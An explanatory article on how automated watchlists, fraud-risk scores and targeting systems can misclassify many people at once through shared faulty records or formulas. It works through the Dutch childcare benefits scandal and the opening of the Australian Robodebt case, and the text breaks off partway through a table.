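# Correlated mass misclassification in automated watchlists and targeting systems

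## How one error can misclassify many people at once

Correlated mass misclassification occurs when an automated system puts many people or objects in the wrong category at once because the decisions about them all rely on the same faulty label, record, formula or matching rule. Welfare agencies, border forces, police and armed forces all run systems in which this can happen. The harm to a person depends on what the category triggers, which may be an investigation, an airport search, the loss of a benefit or an air strike. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) reports that welfare agencies in several countries have wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud based on detection algorithms, and that bankruptcies and lost jobs followed.

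A programmer who gets one formula wrong can harm everyone it applies to in the same week, whereas an official who misreads one form harms only one applicant. Each person affected by the formula sees only their own letter and doesn't know about the others. The average error rate may well be the same in both situations, since many separate mistakes over a long period can add up to the same total as one large batch.

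### How data become decisions

A watchlist is a database of named people whom an authority wants its officers to notice. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Screening Database* (2016) describes how the American terrorist watchlist works. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies nominate people, a central office verifies their identities and exports parts of the list to other agencies, and officers check the people they encounter against the exported part. The list holds more than a million people, about 6,000 of them Americans, according to an oversight board's count reported in Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*. *Terrorist Watchlist*, a 2025 report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, explains that the list contains identifying details such as names, birth dates and fingerprints, while the classified evidence on international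 terrorism is kept in a separate repository. An officer at a border desk can therefore check whether a traveller is the person on the list, but usually cannot check whether that person belongs there.

A risk score is a number that a formula gives each person so that an agency can rank them. France's benefits agency has ranked its millions of recipients by alleged fraud risk since 2010, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine*. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* describes a system at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions that scores each claimant and then refers the cases to human agents. Programmers often produce such a formula by giving a statistical model the records of earlier recipients and the outcome of each investigation. The model then picks out the traits that went with a finding of fraud. In Rotterdam,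 the inputs included the length of a person's last relationship, whether they played sport, and comments that caseworkers had typed about them. Experts judged the result little better than random selection, according to Lighthouse Reports (2023). An agency then either sets a score threshold for investigation or works down the ranking until its investigators run out of time.

A target list is a military database of people and places that commanders may decide to attack. Each entry links an identity or a set of coordinates to a category and the intelligence supporting it. Analysts propose entries, commanders approve them, and a planner may assign a weapon to one long afterwards. Misclassified benefit claimants and travellers usually have some form of redress, meaning procedures for correcting the decision and the record, but these can't help someone a strike has killed.

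All of these systems act on a label, the category that a database or a set of training data attaches to a person or object, such as "fraudster" or "military site". The label may not match the ground truth, which is the actual status of the person or object, established independently of the system being checked. For example, an agency that checks a "fraudster" label against the same income record that produced it learns nothing about whether the person committed fraud.

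A false positive is a person or object that a system flags although it does not belong to the class the system is looking for. How many of a system's flags are false positives depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the whole population that really belongs to that class. Suppose 100,000 people pass through a system and ten of them belong, a base rate of 0.01%. The system catches all ten and wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the rest. It has then flagged about 110 people, and about 100 of them are false positives. The agency could truthfully advertise 99.9% accuracy while nine flags in ten were wrong. (The SKYNET case applies the same arithmetic to the population of Pakistan.)

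That calculation says how many errors to expect on average. It leaves open whether they arrive in a trickle or all at once.

### The arithmetic of errors that come together

Errors are independent when learning that one case is wrong doesn't change the probability that another is. Correlated errors tend to occur together, usually because many decisions rely on the same faulty label, record, rule, formula or source.

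Take N people, none of whom belongs to the class, and let p be the chance that the system wrongly flags any one of them. Let r be the correlation between any two people's errors. It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the two people are always right or always wrong together. The expected number of false positives is Np whatever the value of r. The variance of that number, which measures how widely it swings from one run of the system to the next, is

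N p(1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) r].

The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. Each of the N people contributes a variance of p(1 − p), and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs contributes a covariance of r p(1 − p). Adding these contributions and taking out the common factor gives the formula. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove it for repeated answers from a language model in *When More Sampling Hurts*, and it appears in much older work on surveys, where members of one household tend to answer alike. Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori give the same expression in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures* and mention its use for loans that default together and storage machines that fail together.

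The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of N, which is why a small r matters so much in a large population. With N = 100,000 and p = 0.1%:

| Correlation r | Mean number wrongly flagged | Standard deviation | If one person is wrongly flagged, the chance for another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | about 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 100 | about 316 | about 1.1% |
| 1 | 100 | about 3,161 | 100% |

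At r = 0, the system wrongly flags between 80 and 120 people in about 95 runs out of 100, so an appeals office staffed for 120 cases will nearly always have enough capacity.

Here, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the standard deviation three times the mean, though most researchers who found a correlation that small between two traits would ignore it. The number of people wrongly flagged cannot fall below zero, so the distribution has to be lopsided, with few errors in most runs and very many in a few. A system that wrongly flags nobody in ten runs out of eleven, and 1,100 people in the eleventh, has exactly this mean and standard deviation. Its appeals office would have no wrongful flags to correct for ten years and then receive more than nine times the cases it has staff for.

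When errors are perfectly correlated (r = 1), the system makes no errors in 999 runs out of 1,000 and misclassifies all 100,000 people in the remaining one. The mean is still 100 misclassified people per run.

In real populations, the correlation between errors varies from pair to pair, but Bay and Yearick point out that the formula still holds if r is the average over all pairs. If 10,000 people have entries from one registry, so that their errors all occur together, and another 90,000 have independent errors, only one pair in a hundred lies within the registry group. The average correlation is then 0.01, and the standard deviation is again about 316. But the danger is quite different, because once in a thousand runs, on average, all 10,000 people in the registry group are misclassified together. The variance can show that errors may cluster, but it does not give the size of the worst cluster.

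The same formula also limits how much evidence a good track record provides. Bay and Yearick show that N correlated cases provide only as much information about the error rate as N/[1 + (N − 1)r] independent ones, which never exceeds 1/r. At r = 0.01, decisions about 100,000 people provide about as much information on the long-run error rate as 100 independent decisions. If the error rate is 0.1%, 100 independent decisions will contain no errors about nine times in ten. A year without errors is therefore weak evidence that the next year will have none, however many people the system processed.

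This analysis is hard to apply to an actual government system because a deployed rule is normally deterministic, so the same data always produce the same flags. It seems best to read p and r as describing what an agency does not know beforehand, such as whether this year's data feed has a fault or whether the new formula is right. Nobody can estimate r from a single deployment, and the values above are illustrations rather than estimates for any agency.

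### When both reviewers trust the same record

Agencies commonly respond to concerns about automated error with human review, in which a person must approve a system's output before it takes effect. Two reviewers should be better than one, but how much better depends on how independent their errors are.

If two reviewers each catch 90% of the errors they can see, and they fail independently, 1% of errors get past both (10% × 10%). But suppose half of the errors are in data that both reviewers trust, such as dates of birth from a population register. Neither reviewer questions that data, so all of those errors survive. Of the other half, 1% survive, so 50.5% of all errors get past both reviewers (50% + 0.5%).

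A third reviewer of the same quality lowers the share of errors missed to 50.05%, and no number of further reviewers will bring it under 50%. Each reviewer still catches 90% of visible errors, and a manager who tested them with planted errors of that kind would confirm this rate. Someone has to look outside the shared record to find the other half. *From Garbage to Gold* (2026) makes the statistical argument for data in general: when measurements have an unobserved common cause, such as a fault in one instrument, combining more of them converges on the shared bias and does not remove it.

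Trained models can also share errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines how likely several models are to all misclassify the same person. If each model is trained on its own independent sample and has probability q of misclassifying that person, the probability that all k models do so is qᵏ. When the models share one sample, retraining with fresh randomness can fix errors caused by random steps in the training procedure, but it does little for errors caused by the sample itself.

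If a rare group of qualified people happens to be absent from the data that several models share, every model may reject them and still have high overall accuracy. For a group that makes up one person in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 37% chance of containing no members, and reducing that chance to 1% takes a sample of about 4,600. Experimental results are consistent with this. All seven AI systems in *ClinEdge* (2026) failed the same 11 of 32 medical cases, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that individually accurate models share more of their errors.

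### Across people, across systems, over time

In the first calculation, one rule applied to all 100,000 people, and the errors were correlated across people. A faulty income formula produces this pattern, as does a matching rule that treats everyone with a certain surname and birth year as the same man. Such errors harm many people, but may harm each person only once.

Errors are correlated across systems when several agencies or firms are wrong about the same person because they hold copies of one record or use the same model. Propagation is the copying of an entry, along with any error in it, into other databases and decisions. A person affected by such an error may get the same refusal from several offices, even though each looks like a separate chance. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows formally that when many decision-makers rely on one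 algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall without any unexpected breakdown, even when the algorithm is more accurate than the alternative for each decision-maker alone.

An error in a shared source has affected many people in Britain's immigration system. One database, with 177 million records, mixed up identity details from different people, which caused trouble at the border and in finding work and housing, according to Biometric Update's *UK data watchdog to investigate country's troubled immigration IT systems*. The Home Office, the ministry in charge, put the share of records affected at about 0.02%, which would be some 35,000 records.

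On 2 October 2024 the Home Office moved border staff to Helios, a federated watchlist system in which the bodies that supply records keep control of them. A dedicated team had corrected errors in the old system in real time, but in Helios only the owner of the source data could amend a record. Over the first ten days staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which no longer had the power to act on them. Staff were also told to leave personal information out of their error reports, which made it virtually impossible to tell whose record was wrong. A temporary reporting route opened on 25 October 2025, and by March 2026 staff had raised more than 6,500 incidents and the Home Office had removed around 5,000 incorrect records. These details come from the data-protection regulator's announcement, ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026).

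Those 5,000 records may have gone wrong for 5,000 unrelated reasons, but they all lacked a route to correction, so a mistake at the source could recur at each crossing. Shared sources can also make errors easier to fix. An error in one place needs only one correction, provided that somebody can make it and that the correction travels as far as the error did, whereas mistakes in separate databases must each be repaired separately. On that view, the fault in Helios lay less in sharing records than in starting to share them before anyone had built a way to correct them.

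When errors are correlated over time, a later decision about a person or place repeats the error of an earlier one. If a yearly review had an independent 50% chance of noticing that an entry was out of date, only about 3% of stale entries would outlast five reviews. If every reviewer reads the same old file and finds nothing wrong with it, every stale entry will remain. GAO lists ways an American can stay on the terrorist watchlist after the grounds for listing them have gone: the evidence turns out to be inaccurate, an innocent traveller's details get into a suspect's record, or circumstances change. The last is awkward because the entry was correct when an official approved it and became wrong without anyone changing it.

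Such an error can remain even after it is found. *Uncorrected* (Freilich and Price, 2026) describes a man who could not get a security clearance because an FBI file wrongly recorded that he had called himself a communist in a radio broadcast. The trial judge found the entry inaccurate and told the FBI to delete it, but an appeals court reversed the order because the law did not require the FBI to correct certain records. The paper also cites the US government's flood maps. Congress accepted that the maps were full of errors and required a revision every five years, but the responsible agency has kept to that schedule for less than half of them, and people still rely on the rest when buying houses.

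### Where a common cause enters

A common cause can enter at five places between the data and the decision:

- The label may mean something other than what its name suggests. Where a model learns from past investigations, "fraud" means that an investigator once recorded fraud, and investigators only looked at some people. Pondera, an American vendor, feeds the outcomes of earlier cases back into its risk score, according to EPIC's *Screening and Scoring Spotlight*, and publishes no error rates. A random audit, which is a check of cases drawn by chance, whatever the system said of them, against ground truth, would show how far the label had drifted.
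- The source record may be false or out of date, and every decision that draws on it inherits the fault.
- Record matching means comparing two databases and acting on people whose entries agree, disagree or are missing. A loose matching rule merges different people who have similar names and birth dates. A strict one fails to connect two entries for the same person, and an agency may then take the gap as a sign of deceit.
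- The formula or threshold may be wrong for everybody to whom it applies. A threshold also works as a dial: an official who lowers it can add thousands of flags in an afternoon with no new evidence about any of them.
- The inference from a group to its members can fail even when the statistic about the group is correct. If 5% of the people with some trait commit fraud, against 1% of everyone else, the trait really is a warning sign, and a rule that flags everyone who has it is wrong about 95% of them.

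The cases below include Dutch childcare benefits, Australian welfare debts, and the bulk matching of records on student visas, voters and child benefit. They also include the US terrorist watchlist, the SKYNET programme for finding couriers from phone records, the Lavender system for listing suspected militants in Gaza, and the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which stemmed from an outdated target database.

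### Correlated error and bias against a group

Correlated error overlaps heavily with bias, but either can exist without the other. A system is biased against a group when it wrongly flags members of that group more often than members of another. Errors are correlated when a mistake about one person means that mistakes about others are more likely.

Suppose a system wrongly flags 2% of the people in one district and 0.5% of those elsewhere, with every error independent of the rest. The system is biased, but its errors are uncorrelated once you know where a person lives. A second system uses a new data feed that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of swapping the day and month in every date of birth at once, which would make the system flag the whole population. Its errors are perfectly correlated, even though it treats every group alike. An auditor who compared error rates between groups would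 object to the first system and pass the second, and equalising the rates between districts would not prevent the date-of-birth error.

Research on shared models supports distinguishing repeated errors against the same individuals from disparities between groups. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that when decision-makers share training data, bad outcomes are reliably more concentrated on the same people. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups, so comparing group averages would understate it. But the two problems are also linked. Across eleven datasets, *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups and Bommasani, 2023) found people whom every available model misclassified. Analyzing the models together also revealed racial disparities that were absent from human judgements.

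Errors are both more frequent in a group and correlated with each other when membership of the group is their common cause. A rule that counts a second nationality as a sign of fraud raises the error rate for everyone who has one, and it is wrong about all the honest people among them for the same reason.

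## Dutch childcare benefits: suspicion applied to groups

During the 2010s the Dutch tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded repayments that could run to tens of thousands of euros. Families lost jobs and homes over the debts, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The tax authorities used an algorithm that counted foreign citizenship against applicants, and people often blame the affair on this algorithm and call it racist. But the authorities also had a fraud team, a severe reading of the law, an automatic accusation of bad faith and a blacklist, any of which could harm parents the algorithm had never selected.

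### Paying first and checking later

The Dutch state refunds part of what parents pay a registered childcare centre or childminder. About 583,000 households receive this benefit, according to the Dutch data protection authority's 2020 report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The refund covers up to 96% of the cost for a low-income family and a third for a high-income one, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Parents estimate their income and hours of childcare for the year ahead, and the benefits division of the tax authorities pays an advance before checking much. It settles the final amount after the year ends and can reopen it for up to five years.

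Parents who have to predict next autumn's working hours will sometimes get them wrong. The system is also easy to cheat. In 2013 it emerged that a criminal gang had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. The *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, reports that the gang had claimed housing and healthcare subsidies, but that the hard line politicians and the public then demanded also covered childcare benefit.

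### The risk classification model

From 2013 the benefits division ran new applications, and changes to existing ones, through a risk classification model. Staff trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications and kept adding new examples. The resulting scorecard assigned points to a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and childminder. Each application received a risk score from 0 to 1, which was higher the more the application resembled the incorrect ones.

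Staff told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that the model scored all the applications every month and that the 100 with the highest scores went to a civil servant for a manual check. But the division said elsewhere that it checked, in principle, every application scoring above 0.8 and then added those with the next-highest scores. Low-scoring applications went through automatically.

The model was trained to flag inaccurate applications, a much broader category than fraud. The division's director said its purpose was to catch mistakes early, so that parents would not face a large bill a year later. Amnesty International still calls it fraud monitoring, because the tax authorities' own policy documents from 2016 describe this kind of supervision as a way to spot abuse early. Both descriptions seem fair, because the label in the training data meant "incorrect application", but the official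 who opened the file could then treat the applicant as a fraudster.

One of the indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. On the scorecard for May 2018, one answer carried 8 points and the other −1, and a missing or unknown nationality also carried 8. The director said that not being Dutch raised the risk, so the 8 points presumably went to non-citizens. She added that citizenship alone could never produce a high score. That is true of any single indicator on such a scorecard, but a nine-point difference still moves every non-citizen closer to the cut-off at the same time, for a reason unrelated to what they wrote on the form.

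Under Dutch law, foreign applicants' entitlement depends on lawful residence. But the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found no indicator for lawful residence on any scorecard. The division had instead used whether applicants were Dutch, which the regulator judged both unlawful and discriminatory. The division dropped this indicator in October 2018 because training showed that it no longer helped to predict errors. The tax authorities say they had used it since 2013, though the surviving documents prove its use only from March 2016.

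The model counted a Dutch citizen with a second passport only as Dutch, although many accounts of the affair say it used second nationality. Second nationality mattered instead in the manual work of fraud investigators.

The civil servant who checked a selected application could not see which indicators had raised its score. Someone who knew that the trouble was an unusually distant childminder could have checked the address and moved on. Someone who knew only that the system had picked the file had to look for anything wrong with it, and could not discount the score if citizenship had pushed it up. (Reviewers tend to defer to a machine's flag even when they can see more than this.)

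If the model selected a parent, the advance could be delayed, and the parent would usually get a request for documents. If the documents satisfied the official, the division paid the arrears with the next instalment. The model may also have reinforced its own past choices, if most of the new training examples came from manual checks. *Principes voor profilering* (May 2026), a report by the Dutch state commission Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, makes this objection to government profiling in general: historical data already contain the results of earlier selective checks.

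### The fraud team and the 80/20 assumption

In 2013 the tax authorities also set up the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF) to pursue "facilitators", people who organise benefit fraud for others. The team suspected that childcare agencies often played this role, so it investigated them. Its conclusions about an agency determined how the division treated that agency's clients.

Its best-known case, CAF 11, concerned a childminding agency. Investigators visited it many times, and the division stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents who used it. When the parents objected, the division took far too long to answer. In the end the investigators found no fraud. According to the Venice Commission, the team had assumed that 80% of the recipients were "bad" and 20% "good". In August 2017 the National Ombudsman, who handles complaints against the government, reported that the treatment of 232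 families had been disproportionately harsh.

Even if the assumption had been right, stopping the benefits of all 232 families would have punished about 46 innocent ones, which the team evidently accepted. The assumption was about the agency, so it applied equally to every client, and its failure affected all of them together. In the variance formula, the correlation between these families' errors was close to 1.

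Before stopping anyone's payments, the division could have tested its assumption that 80% of the clients were cheating by carefully checking five families chosen at random. If the assumption were true, the chance of all five being honest would have been about one in 3,000, so that result would have been enough to reject it.

The investigators also grouped people by nationality. In July 2013 an official requested a monthly list of all applicants' nationalities, so that the division could see whether applications from any one nationality were rising. The regulator could not establish how often these lists were made or how they were used, because the employee concerned had deleted them, citing privacy law. Amnesty International describes another case, in which a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. At most 2.5%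 of them had given any grounds for suspicion.

Officials treated shared nationality or family ties among an agency's clients as a possible sign of organised abuse. But parents often find a childminder through relatives and neighbours, so such ties are probably about as common among the clients of honest agencies. If so, they are not evidence of abuse.

### All or nothing

When a check led to a revision and a recovery, Article 26 of the benefits act provided until 2021 that the parent "shall owe the entire amount of the recovery". The tax authorities took this to mean that a parent who could not prove part of a claim had to repay the benefit for the whole year, even if they had acted in good faith. A missing signature on the childcare contract could be enough to require full repayment, as could a late or incomplete payment of the parent's own share of the childcare costs.

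Suppose a low-income family's childcare costs €10,000 in a year and the state refunds 96% of it. The family must pay the other €400 and prove it with bank statements. If it can account for only €300, under the all-or-nothing approach it must repay the full €9,600. A high-income family with the same childcare and the same missing €100 would have to repay only about €3,300, because that is all it would have received. So the penalty rose with the family's need for the benefit and had little to do with the size of the mistake. After five such years, the poorer family would owe €48,000. The Venice Commission reports real cases in which families received some €30,000 a year and the division reclaimed several years of benefits in full, though the incorrect part was much smaller.

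The advisory arm of the Council of State, which reviews Dutch bills, warned lawmakers not to pass the act without a hardship clause that would let officials make exceptions. The Council for the Judiciary worried that such a clause would bring frequent appeals. Parliament adopted a narrow clause that covered only the effects of the assets test, and did not widen it until 2020.

Like a wrong formula, the all-or-nothing approach was a shared cause of errors. It applied to every parent with incomplete paperwork, whether the model, the fraud team or a routine check had found the gap.

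### "Intent or gross negligence"

Parents who owed money to the benefits division could normally ask for a personal payment plan, under which they paid what they could afford and the division wrote off part of the rest. The division refused these plans to anyone whose file was labelled "intent or gross negligence".

The division was legally required to prove that the parent had acted with intent or been grossly negligent, but in practice it often looked only at the sum involved. According to Amnesty International, officials gave the label by default to parents they had marked as fraudsters if those parents owed more than €3,000 in total or had received more than €10,000 in a year. The €3,000 threshold was meant to speed up decisions on thousands of requests for payment plans.

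The low-income family in the example owes €9,600, so once an official has marked it as fraudulent the label follows, even if nobody has asked what the parents intended. According to the *Vooronderzoek* (2022) of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens), labelled parents kept the standard plan, which spread the full debt over 24 months, although some accounts give the impression that they could no longer pay in instalments at all. This family would pay €400 a month for one year's benefit, or €2,000 a month for five years'. A parent who could not keep up the payments might have wages or belongings seized.

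Between 2012 and 2019, some 25,000 to 35,000 people received the label. A later sample suggested that about 94% of the labels were unjustified, which would be 23,500 to 32,900 people. The reviewers counted a label as unjustified if the file lacked a properly recorded reason or clear evidence, or if the division had not told the parents the grounds, so the 94% is not a false positive rate. Some of those parents may have been careless or dishonest, but they should not have been labelled when nobody could tell from the files.

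### The FSV blacklist

The tax authorities also kept a database of fraud signals, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), which listed nearly 250,000 people. Some entries recorded established fraud, while others recorded only a sign that fraud was more likely. Officials did not always distinguish between the two when they used the data for further analysis and risk selection, so a tip about someone could be treated as established fraud.

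An entry in the FSV could lead officials to examine a person's next benefit application by hand, refuse them a personal payment plan, or turn down a voluntary debt settlement. So a parent who had cleared up a problem with one office could run into it again at the next. In May 2022 the Dutch government acknowledged that the tax authorities' conduct around the FSV had included forms of institutional racism.

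### What the 2014 and 2018 data show

Dozens of parents complained to the College voor de Rechten van de Mens that the tax authorities had discriminated against them, but none could show from their own papers why an official had checked them. The institute therefore obtained data on everyone who had received childcare benefit in 2014 (527,838 people) and in 2018 (664,036). It classed people as of foreign origin if they had a foreign nationality, alone or alongside a Dutch one, or had immigrated since 1989, and everyone else as of Dutch origin. It then compared the share of each group that had gone through each kind of check or received each label. The tax authorities reviewed the analysis code but did not see the institute's interpretation of the results in advance.

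The ratios in the table come from *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*, a summary by the College voor de Rechten van de Mens. A value of 2 means people of foreign origin were affected twice as often, relative to their number.

| Check or label | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before the final settlement | 1.6 | 1.19 |
| Selection by the risk classification model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
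| "High benefit, high risk" rule | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| CAF investigation | 16.10 | programme ended |
| "Intent or gross negligence" label | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| Entry in the FSV (an indication only) | 5.25 | 3.90 |

These ratios compare how often something happened to people, not how often it was a mistake, and they don't adjust for income, family size or the amount of benefit. The institute left the reasons for the differences to be examined in individual cases. But it concluded that the differences were large or persistent enough to presume indirect discrimination, so in each of those cases the tax authorities now have to prove that they did not discriminate.

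The "high benefit, high risk" rule selected large awards for checking without considering nationality, yet in 2014 it selected people of foreign origin 5.6 times as often. Large awards go to families with low incomes and several children in childcare, so a rule based on award size can affect an ethnic minority almost as much as one based on nationality. The same may be true of other indicators in the risk model, in which case deleting the citizenship question would have removed only part of the disparity.

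CAF, where people made the selections, had the highest ratio, roughly double the model's. But the team selected parents by agency, so choosing a few agencies with mostly immigrant clients could produce a very high ratio. That makes the ratio weaker evidence of a general policy than it would be if officials had picked each parent separately. Even so, it is hard to conclude from the table that human investigators were fairer than the algorithm.

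### How much of the harm came from the algorithm

Amnesty International's report on the risk model calls it "a small but important and underreported aspect" of the scandal. The Dutch parliament's inquiry report, *Unprecedented injustice* (Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee, 2020), blames the group approach, the all-or-nothing reading and the gross negligence label. It hardly deals with algorithms, but parliament had excluded risk profiles and blacklists from the committee's remit, so this gap isn't evidence that they did little damage.

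The numbers support Amnesty's description. If the model sent officials 100 applications a month, it sent about 7,200 over six years, far fewer than the 25,000 to 35,000 people who received the gross negligence label. Most of the labelled parents must then have come to the division's attention some other way. The comparison is rough because the division's other account, with a cut-off at 0.8, would allow for more selections, and not everyone the model selected ended up in debt.

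If the law had been milder and the division had reclaimed only the part of the benefit that a parent could not justify, most people the model picked would have faced a late payment, a demand for paperwork and perhaps a small correction. The law, as the authorities read it, turned this into a debt of many thousands of euros.

But the model helped determine who faced that law. Under the all-or-nothing approach, a check was dangerous for any family with imperfect records, and many families probably had them. Families that were not checked kept their money. An algorithm that picked people of foreign origin eight times as often therefore had a large effect on who suffered, even if it had little effect on how badly they suffered.

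The tax authorities also had to show that their data-driven fraud detection paid for itself, which it could do only if they recovered enough money from people accused of fraud. Amnesty calls this a perverse incentive to seize as much as possible, whether or not the accusation was correct. If productivity is measured by money recovered, an official who reclaims a whole year's benefit over a missing receipt looks far more productive than one who reclaims €100.

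### Why appeals failed for years

Parents who wanted to object often could not find out what they had done wrong. When they asked which document was missing, they often got no answer. The benefits division was highly centralised and took complaints only through a call centre. The Venice Commission also mentions what seem to have been internal instructions, from 2013 onwards, not to help these parents.

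Many parents went to court anyway, and some won at first instance. The tax authorities then appealed to the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, which confirmed the all-or-nothing approach. After that, a parent who persuaded a local judge that the demand was absurd could still expect to lose on appeal. Parents could bring thousands of separate cases, but these all depended on the same reading of one article, which the highest court had accepted, so many appeals tested that reading no better than one.

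The cases also did not reveal how the tax authorities had chosen whom to check. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens explains that an administrative judge mainly examines the written grounds for a decision, not whether officials had earlier selected the person in a discriminatory way. The decision letters did not mention selection. Some parents managed to see their files, but these usually showed only that a check had found an error, not why the check had taken place. In court the division could point to a real gap in the paperwork, so each decision looked defensible on its own. It also seems to have kept its general instructions out of the case files it gave the courts.

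On 23 October 2019 the court reversed its position in two judgments, applying the principle of proportionality, which requires a penalty to bear some relation to the fault. Article 26 still had its old wording, so the law had evidently allowed a milder reading all along. The Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee concluded that the administrative courts had for years helped to sustain a ruthless application of the law that went beyond what the law required. Aleid Wolfsen, head of the data protection authority, accused the court of discrimination, as reported in DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021).

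### How the pattern came out

Two childcare businesses were among the first to notice a pattern in the cases. In 2016 a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered that the tax authorities were listing parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet. According to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, a day-care centre in Almere raised the alarm after half of its parents, nearly all of them of foreign origin, had lost their benefits. The businesses could see the pattern because they could compare dozens of families, while each parent knew only about their own case. The newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws later investigated and reported the story.

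In July 2017, after a tip-off, the data protection regulator asked the tax authorities whether they kept data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants, and they replied that they had none. The director of the benefits division withdrew that answer in April 2019. In November 2021 the regulator imposed a fine of €2.75 million, as Computable reported, and noted that the division should have erased the data in January 2014.

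Government officials had also given warnings. In August 2013, social affairs ministry officials were already pointing out that full repayment was a harsh penalty for parents who did not know the rules. In 2017, the tax authorities' chief legal adviser described serious problems with the benefits system in an internal memo, which parliament did not receive in full until December 2020. DutchNews.nl (2022) reported that files released in 2022 showed people in the tax office had known what was going on.

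The Ombudsman's 2017 report on the 232 families could have ended the matter, but officials believed CAF 11 was an isolated case whose problems they had already solved. That view would have been reasonable if the errors had been independent, but CAF 11 resulted from a method and a reading of the law that the division was using everywhere. By March 2020, two further investigations had confirmed that the problems extended well beyond CAF 11. It took lawyers, journalists and a few persistent members of parliament to establish this.

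### Redress and the call to stop profiling

By June 2021 about 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 each, according to Amnesty International. Those payments total at least €570 million. They did not depend on what had gone wrong in each case, and Amnesty objected that they offered no effective remedy for the discrimination. Parents with larger losses needed an individual assessment, and some faced waiting years for it. Nearly half of the childcare benefit applicants whom the government recognised as victims were born outside the Netherlands, according to Statistics Netherlands figures cited by the College voor de Rechten van de Mens.

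The affair also led the government to set up a state commission against discrimination and racism (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme). On 7 May 2026 the commission called on the government to end its current uses of data-driven profiling and restrict any new ones. It argues that profiling repeatedly affects the same groups, that people rarely know they are being profiled, and that correcting the harm can cost billions. Agencies usually defend profiling as more efficient than random selection, but the commission found that they often lack evidence for this. It proposes that agencies check either everyone or a random selection. The commission repeated its call in its final report, as described in Cursor's *State Commission*.

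Under the proposal, an agency whose profile finds errors at twice the average rate would need twice as many checks, drawn at random, to find the same number. But the agency can't know how its profile compares with the average without some random checks, because only they show how common errors are in the population as a whole. If the government keeps using profiles anyway, the commission says, agencies should have to demonstrate beforehand that a profile does not discriminate, and keep monitoring it afterwards. Amsterdam tried something close to this in a later welfare pilot.

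Random selection would have spared people of foreign origin the extra scrutiny the model caused, but it would not have changed Article 26. If the benefits division had drawn names by lot in 2014 and still reclaimed a full year's benefit whenever a receipt was missing, it might have ruined about as many families, though the harm would have fallen more evenly on people of different origins.

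## Australian welfare debts: one wrong income formula

In Australia, an income formula created welfare debts for people who had reported every dollar correctly. Dutch parents who lost their benefit, by contrast, usually had some real gap in their paperwork, which the all-or-nothing rule punished disproportionately. The Department of Human Services used the Australian formula between July 2015 and November 2019 to reclaim welfare payments, in a scheme known as Robodebt. The government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judge Murphy (2021) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*.

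Australian law sets benefits such as the unemployment allowance fortnight by fortnight, so people get help in the weeks when they earn little. Recipients therefore report their earnings every fortnight, but employers gave the tax office only an annual total for each worker, with a period of employment that could be as vague as "this financial year". Robodebt compared the two sets of records.

### A year's pay in equal slices

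The system divided each annual total evenly among the fortnights of the period the employer had given, often the full 26 in a year. If the result did not match what the person had reported, the system sent a letter asking them to confirm or correct the figure online. If they did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply agreed with the annual total, the system treated the averaged pay as their real income and recalculated their benefit. Any overpayment it calculated became a debt, often with a 10% penalty.

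Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year. They truthfully report no income while on benefits. Averaging their A$26,000 over the whole year gives them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing.

The size of the debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose a simplified benefit pays A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight reduces it by A$425, so the system calculates that the government overpaid this person by A$425 in each of 13 fortnights. The person owes none of the resulting debt, which is A$5,525, or about A$6,078 with the penalty.

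The table compares this person with three others who also earned A$26,000 in the year.

| Earnings and reports | True overpayment | Debt from averaging |
|---|---|---|
| A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, on benefit only in the other 13, correctly reports no income | 0 | A$5,525 |
| A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, on benefit only in those 13, reports nothing | A$7,150 | A$5,525 |
| A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights, on benefit throughout, reports it all | 0 | 0 |
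| A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights, on benefit throughout, reports nothing | A$11,050 | A$11,050 |

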